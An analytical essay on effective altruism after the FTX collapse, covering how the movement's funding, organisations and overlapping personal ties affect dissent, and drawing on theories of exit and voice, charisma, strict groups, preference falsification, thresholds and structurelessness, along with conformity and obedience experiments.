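# Norms, social pressure and dissent in effective altruism, and how movements prevent or enable harm

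## Effective altruism and the crises that began in 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can do the most good, and then do it. Some give away a tenth or more of their income, and others choose a career for the good they expect to do. Most of the effort goes to the health of people in poor countries, to farmed animals, and to preventing catastrophes such as pandemics or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026), a member, writes that EAs ask of any cause how many people it helps, whether others already work on it, whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. These questions have led members to bed nets against malaria and to removing lead from paint, and also to odder subjects such as how much insects feel.

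The moral idea behind EA is older than the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even if it ruined a pair of shoes. People in rich countries are in a similar position, since modest donations to health programmes abroad would save children. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits this thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who started EA. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2011. The movement got its name after both organisations had started. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill wrote to colleagues in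 October 2011 that they needed a word for people who lived this way, because "do-gooder" was the current term "and it sucks". About a dozen people then tried combining words like "effective" and "rational" with "altruism".

Nobody knows exactly how large EA is, because nobody keeps a register. Singer speaks of tens of thousands of people. The best counts come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main conferences and website, and they measure contact with its own programmes. For 2025 CEA counted about 58,000 people who took some active step to explore EA, even if only clicking a link in its newsletter. About 10,000 engaged more than once or in more depth, and 4,900 had begun to act on EA ideas in a substantial way, a group that CEA identifies mainly by attendance at its EA Global conferences. Some 2,700 recent alumni of its programmes held jobs that CEA rated as clearly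 high-impact, a count that leaves out people who contribute mainly by giving money. Each of these groups grew by 20–25% over the year, after two years of moderate decline. Most of the trouble described below took place in the core of the movement, which is a few thousand people.

The core is also fairly uniform. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, 68.8% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Youth matters here because people early in their careers depend more on references and introductions.

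### Who holds power

Effective altruism (EA) has no formal membership or elections. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that it also has no leader or spokesperson, which the head of Giving What We Can thinks is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without formal membership, nobody can expel anyone, and no official has to answer to members. Power lies with whoever controls money, jobs, invitations and attention.

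Most of the movement's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, founded it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts its grants since 2014 at more than $8 billion, spread over global health, animals, AI safety and the EA community itself. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article, reports that nearly $490 million of the funder's roughly $840 million in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, chiefly AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Both may be right, since Robinson was speaking of the whole movement over many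 years and the *Jacobin* figures cover one funder in one year.

The shortage of alternative funders matters for social pressure. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) lists "overdependence on a single funder" among the movement's risks. The Animal Welfare Fund, which pools gifts from many donors, raised $9.9 million in 2025, by far its best year, but that was little more than one percent of what Coefficient Giving handed out. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave CEA money to become legally independent. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records $460,000 for this, with a further grant to a US sister charity. None of this shows that the funder has ever punished a critic, but a person who offends its staff, or fears having done so, has few other places to apply.

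CEA had 66 staff at the end of 2025 and spent $21.8 million that year. It decides who gets into EA Global, which 2,943 people attended in 2025, and its Community Health team receives reports of harassment and other mistreatment. Since July 2025 it has also housed EA Funds, a group of donor pools that includes the Animal Welfare Fund. CEA took on EA Funds to make the movement less dependent on one donor. That is a sensible aim, but the same organization now offers an alternative source of grants, controls admission to conferences and receives complaints about mistreatment.

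Effective Ventures (EV) held less visible power. It is a pair of charities, one British and one American, that served as the legal home for many projects. By November 2022 these included CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and about ten others, so staff who thought of themselves as working for separate organisations had the same legal parent. When FTX collapsed, EV followed legal advice and temporarily restricted what staff and board members could say in public.

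Most public argument happens on the EA Forum, which CEA runs. Readers vote posts up or down, which determines how prominently the posts appear, and votes from users who have received many votes themselves count for more. In 2025 some 11,400 people logged in, but fewer than 1,800 both read at least twenty posts and wrote anything, so a small group sets the tone. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing developer doubted that CEA should aim for more users. The developer argued that growth helps people act on EA ideas, which makes sense only if the other half of the project, working out what does the most good, is healthy, and was not convinced that it was.

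### Work, friendship and shared beliefs

The same people appear in several roles. When 80,000 Hours left EV and appointed its own boards, the members included a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy who had once managed 80,000 Hours' advising team; CEA's chief operating officer, who had sat on an EV board; and EV's general counsel, who was about to move to CEA. Robinson ran CEA and EV's American charity at the same time. This is common in small fields, and people who know the work make better trustees than strangers do. But when something goes wrong, the person who should investigate has probably worked with the person under suspicion, or hopes to.

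In places such as Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, members also share houses and date or marry one another. Bankman-Fried lived with colleagues in the Bahamas and for a time dated Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now works at Anthropic. Marriages between colleagues are ordinary, but a member who complains about a housemate's employer or a manager's partner may risk their home and social life as well as their job.

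Employers add a further filter by hiring for "value alignment", meaning that a candidate shares the movement's beliefs and aims. According to CEA's report, communications staff are hard to find because few people have enough context, skill and "values alignment", and many organisations compete for them. There are good reasons to hire for alignment. An employee who cares about the goal needs less supervision, and a charity whose results take decades to appear can hardly tie pay to results. But it also keeps out people who would find the group's habits strange and say so, and it gives those already in the group a reason not to sound unaligned.

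A volunteer organiser who replied to CEA's report described the effect in local groups. The organiser wrote that members who earn their living elsewhere and give money are the ones who will evaluate ideas at meetings and mentor younger members without wanting anything back. A group without them fills up with people pitching projects. If that is right, donors with outside jobs contribute more than money, because they can disagree without risking their income.

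### Events since 2022

- November 2022: FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had been the public face of EA, had paid with colleagues for a grant programme called the FTX Future Fund, and is now serving 25 years for fraud; some people in the movement had raised concerns about him years before.
- February 2023: *Time* magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in EA circles. A member of EV's British board resigned the same month over his own behaviour.
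- December 2023: Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that EV had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022, and that its projects would become independent. Giving What We Can left the following August and 80,000 Hours later; in early 2026 CEA was the last project inside and planned to leave by the middle of the year.
- September 2026: The US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", after AI leaders had called for slower development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused EA-linked groups of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported.
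- November 2026: Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion.

The last two events are still unfolding, and both bear on how freely members speak. Outside attacks can quiet a group because opponents may quote whatever its members admit. Olvera wrote in October that much of the movement was not speaking up. Olvera also suspected that some of the people who warn most loudly of human extinction privately think it is less likely than they say, and express certainty "to spur action". This is one member's impression from conversations, but that kind of gap between public and private opinion makes a group hard to correct.

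The Anthropic money could make effective altruism less dependent on a single funder, or it could recreate that dependence. The founders' pledge is about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has granted since 2014, and AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to EA. But neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist, and the pledge does not commit anyone to EA causes. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder and that midsize donors will matter a great deal. Thousands of employees giving separately would be a real change, but their wealth would still depend on one company's share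 price, and many of them would know one another from work.

### Norm, sanction, deference, dissent

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and are prepared to enforce. In a shared flat, for example, the norm may be that whoever cooks also washes the pans. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm. It can be as mild as a sharp note on the fridge for the flatmate who leaves the pans in the sink, or as severe as exclusion or loss of funding.

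Deference means adopting another person's judgement because of who they are, without checking the reasons. A patient who takes the tablets a doctor prescribes without reading the studies is deferring, and is usually wise to. Deference causes problems when the trusted person has no special knowledge of the matter, or when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked. Dissent is a member's open disagreement with the group's beliefs, leaders or practices. A choir singer who tells the conductor at rehearsal that the concert programme is too difficult is dissenting, but one who only grumbles about it on the bus home is not.

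EA has many sanctions but few officials to impose them, so enforcement is uneven. In 2026 Manifund, a platform that raises money for EA projects, hired Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to her part in the FTX fraud. *Jacobin* reports considerable uproar over the hire, but no authority in the movement could have overruled Manifund.

### Three kinds of harm

The events since 2022 involve at least three different harms, though people often discuss them as one failure of culture. A safeguard against one harm may do little to prevent another.

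Fraud by a donor mostly hurts people outside the group, in this case FTX's customers. The proof is in the donor's accounts, which recipient charities rarely see. Charities can still look into a donor's past, limit how much they rely on one person, and decline to vouch for the donor. An open discussion forum helps only if someone with relevant knowledge is willing to post.

When one member abuses another, the evidence is usually one person's word, and the victim may share friends, a landlord or a grant-maker with the accused. It helps to have a confidential way to complain, an investigator with no tie to either side, and a body that can keep offenders away from events. Publicity might expose a fraud, but it can make victims of abuse stay silent.

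A group can make bad decisions without anyone acting in bad faith. EV let about a dozen projects gather inside charities that had no chief executive and, in mid-2022, only one in-house lawyer, and each project's legal risks became risks to all of them. The remedy for this kind of failure is early, open dissent from people secure enough to voice it, and the confidentiality that protects a victim of abuse can get in the way.

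These harms are connected. Bankman-Fried committed the fraud, but charities collectively chose to rely on his money, and deference to people who vouched for him may have made that choice easier. It is also hard to learn much from EA alone, because it has had only one crisis like FTX and its distinctive features all arrived together. Other committed groups, from communes to churches, have faced the same harms with different rules, leaders and sources of money. Comparing these groups with EA could help show which features of a group make each kind of harm more likely to be stopped.

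## Theories of how committed groups handle wrongdoing and dissent

Social scientists studied how committed groups treat critics and wrongdoers long before EA existed. Five of their theories bear on EA's troubles, each starting from a different feature of a group: faith in a leader, the ease of leaving, the sacrifices members make, the fear of speaking first, or the lack of formal rules. The theories came from cases as different as Nigerian railways and the Iranian revolution, so none fits EA, a network of charities, exactly.

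### Authority that rests on a person

The German sociologist Max Weber wanted to know why people obey when nobody forces them to. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he described three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. They may accept it because law defines an official's powers, because tradition gives a chief the right to rule, or because a leader seems extraordinary. Weber called the third kind charismatic authority. It rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities, not on rules or office, and charisma in this sense does not mean charm. He thought a sociologist need not decide whether the leader truly has special gifts, because the followers' belief is enough.

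The leader of such a group has disciples instead of officials, chooses them for their devotion, gives them no fixed duties and settles disputes case by case. A member with a complaint therefore has no rules or office to appeal to. Followers also see recognising the leader as a duty, so they tend to treat doubt as a fault in the doubter. But the leader must keep proving the gift through victories, miracles or prosperity, and followers drift away if these stop for long enough. Weber's theory therefore implies that followers will be lenient towards a successful leader but suddenly withdraw their support after a visible failure.

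Charisma in its pure form does not last. The leader dies or retires, and the helpers want salaries, careers and secure positions. Weber called the resulting change "routinisation". The group may look for a new leader who shows the right signs, accept the person the old leader named, or let the staff choose. It may treat charisma as hereditary or attach it to an office, as the Catholic Church does in holding that ordination empowers a priest regardless of his character. Gifts from admirers become regular income, and favours become posts. For a member with a complaint this is mostly an improvement, since an office has rules and its holder can lose it. But the helpers the leader picked usually write the rules, and they have a stake in the leader's reputation.

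EA fits Weber's account poorly in some ways. It has several prominent founders and no single leader, and its members pride themselves on asking for evidence. Its boards, conference rules and complaints team are roughly what Weber would have expected a maturing movement to acquire. But his point about proof may still apply to large donors. Someone who has made billions by reasoning in the way the group admires seems to confirm the group's beliefs, and members may then check that person's conduct less closely. Ordinary deference to wealth could have the same effect, since few of the investors and politicians who also trusted Sam Bankman-Fried saw him as a prophet.

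### Leaving and complaining

A dissatisfied member can leave or complain in order to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book began with the question of why Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly when competition from lorries for freight should have forced it to improve. Hirschman argued that the shippers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the customers who would have complained most, while the state covered the lost revenue.

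Easy exit can make a movement worse because the members who notice a decline first are often those with the highest standards, and they tend to have other places to go. Loyalty slows this loss because loyal members stay for a while, hoping for improvement and arguing for it. But a complaint carries more weight when listeners know that the speaker might leave.

Hirschman observed that when a group punishes leavers severely, its members lose the threat of leaving as leverage, because they fear that even mentioning it will bring the penalty. He allowed that people may still speak up in groups that are hard to leave. Families and churches can be full of argument, whereas criminal gangs suppress both dissent and departure. He also thought that people who have sacrificed a lot to join may overlook early signs of trouble, then fight harder than others to put things right once the trouble is undeniable.

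People who believe that their organisation's work affects everyone can find it hard to leave, even when they object to what it does. A customer can escape a bad toothpaste by switching brands, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war, and may expect it to go worse without a critic inside the government. Hirschman's example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Colleagues cast them as the resident doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Yet their reason to stay grew stronger as the policy got worse. EA members who think their organisations are helping to prevent catastrophes could reason in the same way for years.

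Hirschman later decided that he had contrasted the costs of exit and voice too sharply. In an article with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled treating exit as generally free, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as costly in time, effort and sometimes money. He now thought that the cost of voice sometimes turns into a benefit, because people can enjoy taking part. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats both exit and voice as costly. In this model, leaders can prevent members from leaving by choosing a policy the members like better, and members who have a voice get a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. Members for whom leaving would always be too costly therefore have little bargaining power.

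Leaving EA is much harder for some people than for others. A software engineer who donates can stop at any time, whereas a researcher who gets references, a flat and grants through the movement would have to replace them all. If Hirschman is right, the engineer can complain more boldly than the researcher, but is also more likely to leave without complaining.

### Why strict groups are strong

Work by Laurence Iannaccone, an economist who studies religion, suggests why people would join a group that is hard to leave. He started from the observation that strict American churches were thriving while more relaxed ones lost members. The singing, the mutual help and the confidence in shared beliefs all improve when others put in effort, which attracts free riders who enjoy these benefits and contribute little. A church cannot easily measure sincerity, so it cannot charge half-hearted members more,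 but it can ask everyone to make a visible sacrifice, such as wearing unusual clothes or giving up alcohol. Half-hearted people then stay away, and committed people, who now have fewer other ways to spend an evening, give the group more of their time.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues point out that very different groups ask for things that leave a member with fewer options elsewhere. Many prison gangs expect recruits to get tattoos, Jehovah's Witnesses give up much of their time, and Ultra-Orthodox Jews dress in a way that sets them apart. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) summarizes the advice to churches as "fish or cut bait".

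As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each member's benefit from a group is 10 times the share of members who are committed, minus 3 if that member is committed. Half the members are committed at the start. The group then introduces a sacrifice that reduces the benefit by 1 for committed members and by 6 for free riders, because free riders have more to give up outside the group.

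| Stage | Benefit to each member | Committed member's net gain | Free rider's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half committed, no sacrifice | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 |
| Half committed, with sacrifice | 5 | 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| After free riders leave | 10 | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | none remain |

Free riders now lose by staying, so they leave. Some might commit instead, but the committed share would still reach 100%, and committed members would gain just as much. The sacrifice itself produces nothing, but it raises a committed member's net gain from 2 to 6.

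Suppose a committed member is considering speaking up about a respected colleague's conduct, and that anyone who does so has a two-in-three chance of being expelled and losing the value of membership. The expected loss is two-thirds of 2, or about 1.3, in the relaxed group and two-thirds of 6, or 4, in the strict group. A member who valued speaking up at 3 would do it in the relaxed group but keep quiet in the strict one, where members have more to lose even though leaders are no more likely to expel them.

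The result depends on how many members are committed at the start. Where 90% already are, a free rider still gains 3 after the sacrifice (9 minus 6) and stays, while a committed member's gain falls from 6 to 5. So in this example strictness helps only a group with a serious free-rider problem. The model also leaves out the group's size, which matters to a movement that wants influence, because the strict group may end up with half its former membership.

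Makowsky's *A Theory of Liberal Churches* (2010) identifies a larger gap in the theory, which explains strict sects well but does less well with groups that demand moderate sacrifice. EA is probably one of these groups. Its pledge of 10% of income is substantial, but people can attend conferences without signing it, and the movement largely leaves clothes and diet up to its members.

EA members face other burdens that could have a similar effect. Years of work on a subject such as insect welfare may count for little with outside employers. Hostility from outsiders can also act as a sacrifice, though one the group didn't choose. Since the US Defense Department turned "effective altruism" into a term of abuse, being linked to EA has probably become a bigger drawback for people who were only mildly interested. By Iannaccone's reasoning, such pressure would leave a smaller, more committed movement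 whose members have more to lose by speaking up.

### Hidden opinions and the fear of going first

A member may keep quiet even when expulsion is unlikely, just because nobody else is speaking up. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest.

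Kuran's explanation was preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately believes, because of expected social costs. In his model each person picks the public position *y* that gives the highest total of two things:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputation a person gains from taking a public position, and it grows with the number of others who take it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as the public position moves away from the private view *x*, which the person would express in a secret ballot. The sum leaves out the person's effect on the outcome, because one person among thousands has almost none. People who privately object to the government therefore side with it in public until the opposition looks strong enough for the satisfaction of honesty to outweigh the loss of reputation. Those with the strongest objections switch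 first.

Discontent alone does not start this process. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population wholly favours the opposition, yet nobody supports it in public. If people came to expect that just over 15% would support it, everyone would end up doing so. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that citizens who hid how much they despised their governments gave those governments "an aura of invincibility" and misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

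The model also gives no reputation to people who back neither side. Kuran calls this an extreme simplification, but it resembles life in a movement, where a member who accepts most of EA but rejects one part may irritate insiders and disappoint the movement's enemies.

The pressure to hide an opinion can come from friends as well as from a secret police. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people also fear stigma among close friends, and that dinner parties give guests clues about how private opinion is moving. Abi Olvera suspects that some EAs sound more certain of human extinction than they are, which would be preference falsification if she is right.

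*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models mathematically how action spreads through a group in a chain reaction. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group they must see act before they do the same, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for them. If r(t) is the proportion who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when r(t+1) = r(t).

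Suppose ten people know about the same problem. The first will speak about it unprompted, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. The average number of people each waits for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer would think that the first group shared a serious concern and that the second contained one crank, although nine of the ten people are the same.

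Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, and he reached the same conclusion, that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." He also showed how much the outcome depends on chance. If thresholds in a city are evenly spread and crowds of 100 gather at random, then in just over half of these crowds either nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd happens to lack someone with one of the lowest thresholds.

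Granovetter gave an example in which a person joins in once half the crowd seems to have acted, and each friend counts as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people have acted, including 15 of the person's 20 friends, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in. The same arithmetic can produce silence. If 52 of 100 have spoken up but 15 of the 20 friends have not, the perceived share is 57 out of 120, or 47.5%, and the person says nothing although most of the group has spoken. In a community whose members share houses and employers, friends' silence could easily outweigh a good deal of open criticism from strangers.

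People don't always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated the model with individuals who acted against their own thresholds about 3% of the time. In groups of 1,000 with fairly low thresholds, everyone joined in within about ten rounds, whereas without these mistakes only 26% joined on average. In groups of ten, the mistakes helped much less, and outcomes stayed almost as unpredictable as before. So one missing early speaker probably matters most on a small board or in a shared house. On a large forum, somebody will eventually speak up, but this helps only if other people see the post before early voters hide it.

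The theory of preference falsification is easy to misuse, because a critic can read any amount of agreement as fear. Kuran's model also allows for a group whose members are content, in which no change in expectations could start a revolt. This group looks the same from the outside as a frightened one, so a researcher needs evidence of private views, such as anonymous answers, to tell the two apart.

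### Power without formal structure

Freeman (1972) wrote *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* for fellow activists in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups had rejected leaders and rules as tools of domination. Freeman argued that no group is structureless. People who meet for any length of time will somehow divide tasks and influence among themselves, so a group that refuses formal rules ends up with informal ones. Few members then know how the group reaches decisions, and the rest "must remain in confusion".

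The people who hold power in these groups are often friends who work on the same cause, and seldom conspirators. Freeman describes an elite as a small set of people with power over a larger group to which they belong, usually without direct responsibility to it. Members of the elite talk to one another between meetings, listen to one another more attentively and interrupt one another less. Outsiders need to stay on good terms with them, but the friends do not need the outsiders' approval. New members join the elite by finding a sponsor, which people with full-time jobs rarely have time to do. Because the group never gave these friends their power, it cannot take it away or make them use it responsibly, though they may well do so.

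Freeman also explained why movements without spokespeople end up with stars. Journalists want to know a movement's views, and if it has chosen no spokesperson, they go to whoever is already well known. The members resent this but cannot remove a person they never appointed. If they attack the star, she may stop feeling answerable to them, and the movement loses what little influence it had over her. In the same way, Bankman-Fried became EA's public face without any vote. The movement could not dismiss him, though its charities could have declined his money or kept him off their platforms.

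EA has formal organisations, with boards, budgets and staff, alongside its loose groups. Freeman saw the same mix in the women's movement, where only bodies such as the National Organization for Women could run a national campaign, and members of the loose groups could choose whether to support it. EA may be similar, since a local group can decline to follow CEA but has no say in choosing its chief executive.

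Freeman proposed seven principles for organizing groups without copying conventional hierarchies. They include delegating specific tasks democratically, making those who receive authority answer to those who gave it, rotating jobs, spreading information widely and giving members equal access to resources. EA does fairly well on information, since CEA publishes its attendance figures, spending and staff numbers. It does badly on delegation, because ordinary members do not choose who holds authority, and on access to resources, because one funder dominates.

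*The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), Cathy Levine's reply in the magazine *Black Rose*, called Freeman's essay destructive, though written in good faith. Levine saw the small leaderless group as a deliberate strategy and thought that large formal organisations tended to reproduce the domination that feminists wanted to escape. Freeman had already agreed in part. She thought that unstructured groups were excellent for personal discussion, and that they could get things done if they were small, had one narrow task, and had members who came from similar backgrounds, talked constantly and were not indispensable. A team organising a weekend conference might meet these conditions, but a movement that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year does not.

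Formal structure does not guarantee that a group will prevent harm. Effective Ventures had trustees and legal duties and still let risks from its projects accumulate. Freeman claimed only that formal rules usually leave the informal network in place but give other members a means of challenging it.

### The case for strong norms

These theories can make commitment look more dangerous than it is. A credible opposing view is that strong shared norms make misconduct easier to see and punish. Breaches stand out when everyone knows the rules, members who meet every day are likely to notice them, and the threat of losing membership has force when membership is valuable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some villages had managed shared pastures and irrigation channels for centuries, with members watching one another and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

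The strictness illustration supports this view as much as it supports the worry about silence. If a member who is tempted to steal faces the same two-in-three risk of expulsion, the expected loss from stealing also rises from about 1.3 in the relaxed group to 4 in the strict one. Sacrifice makes expulsion worse for everyone, so its effect depends on whom the group expels. A strict group that usually expels thieves and hardly ever expels complainants is safer than a relaxed one. A norm that members must report wrongdoing could also lower their thresholds for speaking, since each could expect others to back them.

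This protection probably works best against wrongs that break an explicit rule and that other members can see, such as padding an expense claim. It does little about a fraud hidden in a donor's accounts. It can also backfire when protecting the group's reputation is itself a strong norm, because the person who complains is then the one seen breaking a norm. Members may also enforce a rule strictly against a newcomer but find reasons to excuse a founder.

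### Predictions

The theories lead to several claims that evidence could contradict:

- Costly exit suppresses voice. Members whose income, housing and friendships depend on the group should complain less than equally dissatisfied members with outside jobs. If dependent members complain more, that would favour Hirschman's other idea, that people fight hardest for what has cost them most.
- Members judge their leaders leniently. The same offence should bring a lighter penalty when a leader commits it, a difference that psychologists call transgression credit and have tested in laboratories. If Weber is right, this leniency should also end suddenly once the leader visibly fails.
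- Public agreement overstates private agreement. Anonymous answers should be more critical than signed ones, and the gap should be widest on subjects where criticism costs most. If there is no gap, silence probably means consent.
- Missing formal structure hides power. Members of loosely organised groups should find it harder to name who makes decisions, or to explain how anyone could overturn one. Informal leaders should also keep their influence after misconduct for longer than leaders whom somebody can dismiss.
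- Strong norms protect members. If the opposite view is right, demanding groups should catch and punish more of the misconduct that takes place among them than relaxed groups do. Records from communes and churches allow a partial check, but a strict group that uncovers ten offences can look worse on paper than a lax one that uncovers none.

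## Experiments on conformity, dissent and leniency towards leaders

Psychologists can test several of these predictions by putting people under social pressure and changing one thing at a time. These experiments give clear answers, but the results often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and only about half of the papers held up. Even odds are therefore a reasonable starting point for a finding that nobody has repeated. Experiments on conformity have held up much better than that, and experiments on moral licensing much worse.

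### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch invited American students to take what looked like an eyesight test. Members of a small group said aloud, one after another, which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one was a real participant, and the others worked for Asch. On some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the test alone almost never made a mistake, but Asch's 123 participants gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of the rigged rounds. About a quarter never gave in, while a few gave in nearly every time.

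Asch then varied the number of opponents. One had little effect, two produced errors on 13.6% of rounds and three on 31.8%, and adding more made little difference. When one of the actors gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one actor disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. Apparently most people could stand being in a minority as long as they weren't alone in it. Someone who objects at a meeting for a poor reason may therefore make it easier for somebody with a good reason to speak.

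Other researchers have repeated the basic result many times. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith of 44 close replications, which had an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader ran their own version with 210 students in Bern, using five actors per group. Students paid a flat fee gave the wrong answer on 33% of the rigged rounds, compared with 25% for those who also earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online record of replications, also lists a successful 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, with an error rate of 35.4%.

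A franc is a small reward, and the few experiments with bigger ones have had conflicting results. In a 1996 study by Robert Baron and colleagues, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study had only 90 participants, but the result makes sense, because people who badly want the right answer and can't work it out have a good reason to copy others. EA members care a lot about being right on questions that are very hard to check, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century, and that concern might make them defer more.

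Franzen and Mader also asked their students five political questions. The actors all said yes to a question in some sessions and all said no in others. When the actors wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of the students agreed, and when the actors opposed it, 29% did. Suppose that a share *c* of people repeat whatever the group says and the rest give their private opinion, with a share *p* of the rest in favour. Then:

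Share saying yes when the group says yes = c + (1 − c)p

Share saying yes when the group says no = (1 − c)p

The difference between the two is *c*, whatever people privately think. On this simple model, 43% of the students followed the group on trade unions, and about half of the others were in favour. The average across the five questions was 38%. Few students can have felt strongly about these mild questions, and people might resist the group more on a belief that matters to them.

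Franzen and Mader found that intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who gave in. Openness to experience was the only trait they measured that did, and they want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. A movement that recruits intelligent people therefore shouldn't assume that they will think independently.

### When other people refuse

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s tested obedience to an authority. Participants believed they were giving a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he got a memory question wrong, while an experimenter told them to go on. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went all the way to 450 volts. In another version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. When an actor gave the shocks and the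 participant did a minor supporting job, 37 of 40 stayed until the end.

The effect of peers who refuse is less certain than textbooks suggest. Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping everyone after 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% of participants who faced the experimenter alone were ready to go on, compared with 63% of those who had just watched another person refuse, a difference well within the range of chance. Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two, and that person quit at 90 volts, before the victim had demanded to be let out, so participants may have thought the refusal premature. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, also found that his experimenter had often departed from the script and that many participants had doubted the shocks were real.

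Participants in Asch's line test could see the right answer, and some told him afterwards that they just hadn't wanted to stand out. In Milgram's shock experiments, participants had to decide whether an expert knew something they didn't. A member of a movement who suspects that a donor is dishonest is more like Milgram's participants, because the people vouching for the donor might have information that the member lacks.

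### Punishing people for a norm one doesn't believe in

Conformity explains why people go along with a norm they privately reject, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue that people who have merely gone along with the group worry that others will see through them, so they criticise dissenters to look sincere.

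In one experiment, participants at a wine tasting heard other tasters agree on ratings that the wines did not deserve, and many gave similar ratings. One taster then gave an honest opinion. Participants who had gone along with the group criticised this person when the others could hear them. An experiment in which people judged an academic text produced the same pattern. In a third study, observers thought that people who enforced a norm supported it more sincerely than people who only complied. If this happens outside the laboratory, it makes preference falsification much harder to detect, because the people who attack a critic most loudly may partly agree with the critic.

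Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that people often suspect those who volunteer to enforce a norm of having something to hide. In their experiments, this suspicion depended partly on whether people in that setting had a reason to fake commitment. A community where jobs and grants go to the committed plainly gives people such a reason, so its members might discount shows of zeal, which would then protect nobody from suspicion. Finding out whether a given group believes or discounts such zeal would require asking its members in private.

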